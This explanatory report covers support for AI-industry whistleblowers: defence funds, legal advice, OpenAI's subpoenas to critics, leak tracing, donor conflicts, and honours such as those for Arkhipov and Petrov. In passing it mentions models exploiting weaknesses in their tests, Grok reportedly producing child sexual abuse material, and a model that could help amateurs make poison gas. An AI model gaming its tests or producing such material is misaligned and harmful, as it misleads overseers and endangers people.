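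For a well-paid engineer, legal fees may not be the largest loss. If she loses a year's pay of $557,000 and spends $200,000 on lawyers, a fund that pays the whole legal bill covers about 26% of her loss. AIWI also cites estimates that whistleblowers in such cases later earn 7–10% less a year, which for her would be $39,000–56,000. The funds typically don't cover long-term living expenses.

Whistleblower Aid represents whistleblowers and helps them contact it securely. According to AIWI, about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in technology, including ones at Facebook and Twitter. The National Whistleblower Center is better known for advocacy, and runs a campaign asking people to write to their senators in support of Grassley's bill.

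### From a doubt to a disclosure

Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco notices that her company is about to release a model based on safety tests of an earlier version. (Anonymous insiders made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2025.) She doesn't know whether later training could have made the model more dangerous, and asking colleagues would draw attention to her.

She uses her own computer to send an anonymous question through AIWI's Third Opinion service. Without naming the company or the model, she asks how much a model's scores on tests for dangerous abilities can change with further training. This lowers the risk that her employer learns of her doubts before she has decided what to do.

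AIWI can get her an outside opinion. It agrees with her on suitable experts, asks them her question in confidence, and passes on their answers through an encrypted tool. This lowers the risk of a false alarm, which also helps the company. If the experts tell her the difference is trivial, she can drop the matter. But if her question is vague, the answer may be too, and she can't add details without giving away secrets.

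**Legal advice.** Most insiders look for a lawyer far too late, according to AIWI. Courts generally can't force a lawyer and client to reveal what they told each other. An insider's messages to AIWI before she hires a lawyer may not have that protection, so if an expert needs to see confidential details, her lawyer should bring the expert in. The lawyer also reads the agreements she has signed and tells her which documents to leave alone. This lowers the risk that she accidentally breaks the law or loses her legal protection.

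**The choice of recipient.** If the company promised in its published framework to test the final version of each model, she can report a breach of SB 53 to California's attorney general. If it has misled investors about the tests, she may also have a case for the SEC. SB 53 would not protect her if she gave the same information to a newspaper. Choosing well lowers the risk that she faces retaliation she can't contest, or that her report goes to someone who can't act on it.

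A whistleblower can report anonymously, but her company may still be able to identify her. According to AIWI's review of 22 cases at AI and technology companies, OpenAI's security staff built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages and documents to see who had access to the leaked information. For example, an article might contain three secret facts, which 40, 25 and ten employees respectively could have known. If only two employees could have known all three, the company can narrow its search to them.

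Psst runs a service called the Safe, where workers can deposit their concerns and Psst can match them with colleagues who have similar ones. Disclosing as a group lowers the risk for the sources. If three people each supply one fact, a search for someone who knew all three facts won't find any of them. However, it may turn up employees who knew all three and told nobody, so innocent colleagues can come under suspicion.

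A whistleblower who is fired may need help with rent, therapy and finding a new job, as well as a lawyer. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but he was still unemployed when AIWI wrote up his story. Help after disclosure makes whistleblowers less likely to have to accept a poor settlement because they have run out of money, but it can't do much if employers in their industry don't want to rehire them.

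Krupski is one of six named people in the review. Three of the others founded organisations, and one still works for the company he criticised. At least three of the six had legal support. AIWI found that all six cases led to some change at the company. But it chose them from more than 70, and insiders who achieved nothing are less likely to become well known, so the evaluator can't use the review to estimate how likely she is to succeed.

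### Do staff trust their own companies' channels?

Insiders who trust their company's reporting channel need less outside help, but there is little good evidence on how many trust it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of blacklisting and 40% fear of losing equity.

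The 82% is weak evidence about safety staff at the largest AI companies. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the figure would include someone who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" is a much broader group than the few thousand people who build and test the most advanced models. Someone who stays silent in a meeting might also still trust an anonymous hotline.

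AIWI and Coventry University have designed a more relevant survey. It asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops them speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. It was still open in June 2026, and no results are publicly known. AIWI plans to screen out impostors partly by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer.

Those questions can't correct for who chooses to take part. Suppose the six companies have 10,000 eligible staff, of whom 2,000 distrust their reporting channels. If 6% of the distrustful employees reply but only 2% of the others do, 120 of the 280 replies will be distrustful, or 43% instead of the true 20%. The survey could also understate distrust, because the most frightened employees may not trust the survey either. AIWI gives them more reason for distrust by promising to collect no metadata while also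 saying that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

Interviews suggest some of the reasons. One insider told AIWI in 2025 that they knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected that using the official channel would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist whose study the University of Manchester publicised, interviewed AI engineers and concluded that they knew and cared about ethical problems but that raising concerns harmed them professionally. Interviews like these can show that the fear exists but not how common it is.

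### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

AI companies can involve people who never worked for them in expensive legal disputes. In August 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time staff that supported the bill. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin.

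Later that month, a man brought legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of a watchdog called the Midas Project, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that at least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas.

The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces the demands made of Encode. OpenAI asked about Encode's possible links with Musk or Meta, and demanded the identity of everyone who had ever funded Encode and all its documents and communications about SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI also wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said OpenAI had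 in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI reasonably wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine way to gather facts, and said that lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate. He also said that the deputy had called ahead, and that OpenAI had suggested changes to SB 53 but never opposed it. In the post Kwon was answering, Calvin had said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext.

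Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk, at least in Encode's case, because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed everything Encode had written about a safety bill. It is also weaker for the Midas Project, which Johnston said had no part in the lawsuit. Kwon suggested that the Midas Project had suddenly formed around the time of Musk's suit. Johnston answered that it was 19 months old and had described Musk's AI company as much worse than OpenAI, according to Futurism.

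Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure whether it meant to frighten its critics, but the requests could easily frighten the critics' sources. An OpenAI employee who had talked to Johnston in confidence would have had to wonder whether the company's lawyers would learn her name.

Encode's lawyers objected to the request for private communications, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied. Even an objection takes legal work. If a hypothetical group with an annual budget of $150,000 needed fifty hours of that work at $600 an hour, the $30,000 bill would take a fifth of its budget. The same bill would be negligible for OpenAI, which was then worth $500 billion. Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage. Without insurance, a watchdog has to think harder about publishing any accusation, even a true one. A group like his might not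 qualify for the defence funds either, unless it was supporting a particular whistleblower.

Some people connected with OpenAI publicly sided with the critics. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the subpoenas didn't seem great, and said he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". Helen Toner, a former board member, criticised "intimidation tactics" in the company's policy work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, guessed that almost nobody working there knew about the subpoenas. Achiam deserves the most credit because OpenAI still employed him.

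### Lower pay, and jobs after leaving

Critics who work outside the companies also give up a lot of money, even when no one retaliates. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has advertised research posts at £65,000–145,000, far below the $557,000 median that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic engineers. If an American non-profit pays $200,000, a researcher who could have worked at Anthropic gives up $357,000 a year, or nearly $1.8 million over five years. That is close to what Kokotajlo expected to lose. The estimate excludes any rise in the share price.

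She has a weaker claim to repayment than a dismissed whistleblower, because she knew the salary when she took the job and nobody wronged her. Teachers and public defenders make similar choices. Still, the public benefits from having experts who don't depend on AI companies, and fewer people will do the job if it requires giving up a house. It isn't obvious that donors would do more good by raising salaries than by hiring more researchers. With $1 million a year, they could raise ten researchers' salaries by $100,000 each or hire five more at $200,000.

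Some people who leave can get funding. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that two former Google researchers had raised $6.5 million for a non-profit, Sampura Research, with another $4.2 million pledged. They want to combine human reviewers with AI to stop models from exploiting weaknesses in their tests. Like the grants for Gebru's institute, this money pays for future work and doesn't compensate the founders for anything they gave up by leaving.

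Other former insiders have found work through their reputations. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. William Saunders left OpenAI, signed the 2024 letter and testified to the Senate, and he now works at Anthropic. His case suggests that people who criticise one AI company can still work at another. But a critic who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to be gentler about Anthropic than about OpenAI.

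### Who gives the money

AI safety non-profits depend on a few large donors, and some of them have ties to the companies that whistleblowers may accuse. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Stan also reports that future giving, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. One of these, Anthropic's, took place in November.

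The money for scrutinising AI companies may therefore grow and shrink with their share prices. Suppose a defence fund's largest donor owns $500 million of Anthropic shares, and an Anthropic engineer asks the fund for $200,000 to prove that the company faked a test. If the news cut the share price by 5%, the donor would lose $25 million. No donor is publicly known to have blocked a case for this reason, but the engineer can't check whether one has. The fund could reassure her by taking donations several years in advance and never telling donors who has applied.

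Support from donors can also make a warning look paid for. Frances Haugen, who gave Facebook's internal documents to the SEC and the press in 2021, had help from Whistleblower Aid. Politico reported that a foundation belonging to Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before. Haugen said she was living on her own money, some of it from cryptocurrency, and accepted help only with travel and similar costs. Her funding hardly affected the credibility of her evidence, because the documents were Facebook's own. Someone whose warning is a prediction about superintelligence that nobody can check would find it harder to dismiss questions about her funding.

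The funds can reasonably reply that they pay expenses, not a fee for speaking. AIWI adds that the programmes it lists support only whistleblowing that is in good faith, in the public interest, and based on legally obtained information. Naming the donors would also help, because a company can easily turn undisclosed funding into an accusation, as OpenAI's suspicions about Encode show. Some donors might stop giving if companies could then subpoena them too, so a fund could reasonably name its large donors and leave out people who give $50.

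### Who gets help

An insider can't ask these organisations for help without knowing they exist. Someone with friends in AI safety will hear of a suitable lawyer within a day, and donors are more likely to trust a researcher they have met. In 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI annotation workers reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material. They probably had fewer such friends. Because they label data for a living, they are also likely to have less savings and equity than the researchers, and to need more help with rent.

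There is some evidence that these organisations don't help only famous researchers. Organisations in AIWI's directory have supported Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content in Kenya for a contractor, and anybody can request a free, anonymous first conversation. AIWI says whistleblower lawyers can consult its experts if they need help understanding a technical complaint.

This shows who can apply but not whom the funds turn away. Transformer reports that AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants AI companies to publish statistics on how often staff use their whistleblowing channels and what happens to the reports. The defence funds could likewise publish how many people applied, how many they refused and how much the rest received. With only a few applicants a year, they would have to combine several years' figures so that no company could work out who had asked for help.

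## Honours given afterwards: Arkhipov, Petrov and the Future of Life Award

Unlike defence funds, which try to help people during a dispute, honours usually come long after it. The Future of Life Institute, which graded AI companies' whistleblowing policies, gave its first two Future of Life Awards to the Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Many people credit each with preventing a nuclear war, and both had died before they won. Neither was a whistleblower, since they acted inside the chain of command and told the public nothing at the time.

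### Arkhipov in 1962

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union secretly sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The captains had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one submarine, B-59, to surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board and helped to calm him.

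Accounts of Arkhipov's role differ. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to the launch and Arkhipov alone refused. Vadim Orlov, who ran radio interception on B-59, gave a less dramatic account in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). He said that Savitsky lost his temper under water, then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer.

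The National Security Archive (2022) places the crisis after the submarine surfaced. American planes blinded Savitsky with searchlights and fired past the boat, so he ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway, delaying Savitsky. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called him back. This version comes mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine.

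The historian Sergey Radchenko told Meduza in *Closer now than ever* (2024) that the evidence for Arkhipov's story was "not particularly convincing", because it is all oral history and the documents Russia declassified in 2022 don't mention the incident. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, leaves out his own part. Arkhipov was unhappy that the story had come out, and thought it was meant to discredit Soviet commanders.

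If the Americans had been attacking, Arkhipov's advice could have killed everyone on board, including him. The risk to his career was probably smaller, because he was advising a captain rather than defying a superior. His superiors couldn't reward or punish him for it, since the submarine commanders kept the incident quiet for decades.

The superiors were angry that the submarines had let the Americans find them. Dubivko, who commanded another of the four submarines, recalls in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that the official inquiry looked only for broken rules, and that Marshal Grechko reportedly said he would sooner have sunk than surfaced. The head of the navy was kinder and wrote, "Do not punish the commanders." Arkhipov eventually became a vice admiral, so he is a poor example of a ruined career.

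### Petrov in 1983

Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

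Petrov broke protocol, and if he had been wrong he would have withheld warning of a nuclear attack. His commander at first praised him and promised a reward, but his superiors then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log. Petrov said that in the end they neither rewarded nor punished him, because rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. The army moved him to a less sensitive post, and he retired early and had a nervous breakdown, though he denied being forced out.

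Experts disagree about how close the world came to war. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear strategy, thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if Petrov had reported an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says that at least three layers of command would have assessed the report first, and that the Soviet Union would have waited for actual explosions before retaliating. Radchenko calls the evidence on this incident "a little bit unreliable" too.

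### The Future of Life Award

The award is for people who made the present much better than it might have been and got little recognition at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award* says that each winner receives $50,000, funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Anyone can nominate a candidate, and the institute chooses the winners and pays $3,000 to whoever nominated them.

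| Year | Recipients | Honoured for | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Averting nuclear war in 1962 | 55 years |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Averting nuclear war in 1983 | 35 years |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the 1972 ban on biological weapons | 47 years |
| 2020 | William Foege, Viktor Zhdanov | Helping to eradicate smallpox by 1979 | 41 years |
| 2021 | Stephen Andersen, Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon | Protecting the ozone layer through the 1987 Montreal Protocol | 34 years |
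| 2022 | John Birks, Paul Crutzen, Jeannie Peterson, Alan Robock, Carl Sagan, Georgiy Stenchikov, Brian Toon, Richard Turco | Discovering and publicising nuclear winter in the early 1980s | 40 years |
| 2023 | Edward Hume, Lawrence Lasker, Nicholas Meyer, Walter Parkes, Brandon Stoddard | Two 1983 films about nuclear war | 40 years |
| 2024 | Batya Friedman, James Moor, Steve Omohundro | Founding work in computer ethics and AI safety | 16–39 years |

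At least eight of the 24 recipients died before they could accept the award. Petrov died 16 months before his award, and his daughter collected it.

Only the three 2024 winners received the award for work on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Laying the foundations for ethics and safety in computing and AI* (2024) describes recipients as "unsung heroes", but these three were scholars who contributed ideas and did not have to defy an employer to do so. No later award is publicly known.

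### Honours for AI insiders

TIME put Kokotajlo on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2024, about five months after he left OpenAI. It had included Gebru in its general list of influential people in 2022. These lists measure influence rather than good conduct, and Sam Altman was on the AI list a year before Kokotajlo.

Lukasz Krupski, the Tesla whistleblower who had questioned the safety of the company's driver-assistance software, received a whistleblowing prize from the non-profit Blueprint for Free Speech in 2023. That is about as close as any whistleblower prize has come to AI safety. No such prize is publicly known to have gone to someone from a company that trains the most advanced AI models.

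Researchers have been better recognised. In 2025 AAAI, the main American association of AI scientists, gave Berkeley professor Stuart Russell $25,000, partly for his leadership in creating the field of AI safety, according to AAAI's *AI for Humanity Award*. Russell deserves recognition, but a professor can do this work without losing his job.

### What a prize can and cannot do

An honour can correct the record when an employer has a reason not to. To honour Petrov, his superiors would have had to admit that their warning system was faulty. The American foundation that honoured him had no such embarrassment to avoid, and a former UN secretary-general praised his judgement at the ceremony. Money or a court order does not give someone public recognition for acting well, and a settlement often leaves open whether they did.

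But a prize can also spread an inaccurate account. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* records that in 2002 the head of the National Security Archive summarised the submarine story for reporters as "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The Future of Life Institute still states that he "prevented a nuclear strike", although it says only that Petrov "may have". Juries like clear heroes and don't usually question witnesses closely. A prize for an AI insider should have a more careful citation, because the insider's company will point out every mistake in it.

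Honours also give people an example to follow. Some people in AI safety mark 26 September as Petrov Day, and an engineer who knows the story may find it easier to imagine trusting her own judgement under pressure. The prize money is a very weak incentive by comparison. At an interest rate of 5%, $50,000 in 35 years is worth about $9,000 today, so a 10% chance of winning it is worth about $900, too little to persuade anyone to risk $500,000.

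An honour can restore a person's standing only if they receive it while they are still working and from people their employers respect. An AI company might not respect a prize from an institute that campaigns against its plans. Arkhipov's widow said he felt that nobody had appreciated what the crews went through, and the award came 19 years after his death, too late to change that.

These honours do not cover living costs. Petrov's first international award, in 2004, came with $1,000, and he did not receive one worth €25,000 until 2013. Krupski had won his prize but was still unemployed when AIWI wrote about him. If $50,000 reached an engineer within a month of her dismissal, it could pay for a lawyer in a simple retaliation case, but no prize jury could examine her case properly in that time, so she needs a defence fund first.

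### Two evaluators and one vindication

Suppose two evaluators at different companies get the same alarming test result. Each reasonably thinks there is a 10% chance that an important safeguard doesn't work. Both tell the authorities, and each loses their job and $500,000. Investigators find that only the first company's safeguard was broken. Newspapers call the first evaluator a hero, and hardly anyone remembers the second.

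Philosophers call this moral luck, a term from a 1976 exchange between Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Nagel described a lorry driver who has neglected to check his brakes. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, we blame him far more than an equally careless driver who meets no child. Yet most of us also think that people are responsible only for what they control, and neither driver controls where children run. The evaluators raise the same problem, but with praise instead of blame.

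People find it hard not to judge decisions by their outcomes, even when they believe they shouldn't. In "Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation" (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to perform an operation with an 8% risk of death. Participants rated the decision as better when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that the patient had died, although the surgeon had the same information in both versions.

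There is a decent argument for honouring outcomes anyway. We owe gratitude to people who actually helped us, and the first evaluator did expose a broken safeguard. The Future of Life Award mostly honours outcomes, because its stated test is whether the world turned out better. Outcomes are also easier to check than reasoning, and being right is some evidence of having reasoned well.

Being right is weak evidence of care, though, if careless warnings are common. Suppose insiders make 20 careful warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, and 400 careless ones, each with a 1% chance. On average, two careful warnings and four careless ones will come true. A prize for being right would go mostly to careless people, and 18 of the 20 careful ones would get nothing. If moral credit is for what people did, as the idea of desert implies, both evaluators deserve equal credit, but we can also thank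 the first.

Petrov's case shows how demanding this view is. He later said that he had never been sure the alarm was false. But even if he thought there was a 50% chance that the missiles were real, calling it a false alarm was a good decision, because reporting a false attack might have helped to start a war, while dismissing a real one would have deprived Soviet leaders of only a few minutes of warning. The decision would have been just as good if five missiles had then landed, but nobody would have given him a prize for it.

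### When the disaster never comes

A successful warning removes the best evidence that it was needed. If an evaluator reports that a model can help amateurs make poison gas, and the company cancels the release, there will be no attack, but there would also be none if she had been wrong. Radchenko makes the same point about 1962 in Engelsberg Ideas, writing that nobody can quantify something that didn't happen.

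A jury could still judge her decision by what she knew at the time if she or her lawyer had kept a dated record of her evidence, how likely she thought the danger was, and what might have changed her mind. The jury could give that record to experts without telling them what happened next, which is the simplest protection against the bias that Baron and Hershey found. It could also mix in invented cases so the experts couldn't assume every file came from a hero. The experts would then say whether a careful person could have reached her conclusion, whether she had looked for innocent explanations, and whether she told anyone who didn't need to know.

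If a company keeps the exact version of an AI model that worried its evaluator, independent testers can later check whether it really gives amateurs usable instructions, whereas no one can rerun the night of 27 October 1962. The testers can't find out whether a murderer would have asked the model for those instructions, but that matters much less for how much credit the evaluator deserves than for how grateful we should be to her.

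This works badly for broad forecasts. Nobody can rerun a prediction that AI will escape human control, and a forecast of extinction could never win a prize for outcomes, because nobody would be alive to award it if it came true. The jury could judge only the reasoning, and experts disagree about which reasoning is good. A panel chosen by an organisation that campaigns on AI risk would probably be too lenient towards frightening arguments, so it should include some people who find them unconvincing.

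The same jury should be willing to honour someone for finding no danger. Petrov became famous for deciding that an alarm was false, when he thought his colleagues would have passed it on. An evaluator who reports that the evidence doesn't support a popular fear about her company's model may annoy many of the people who give out prizes in AI safety.
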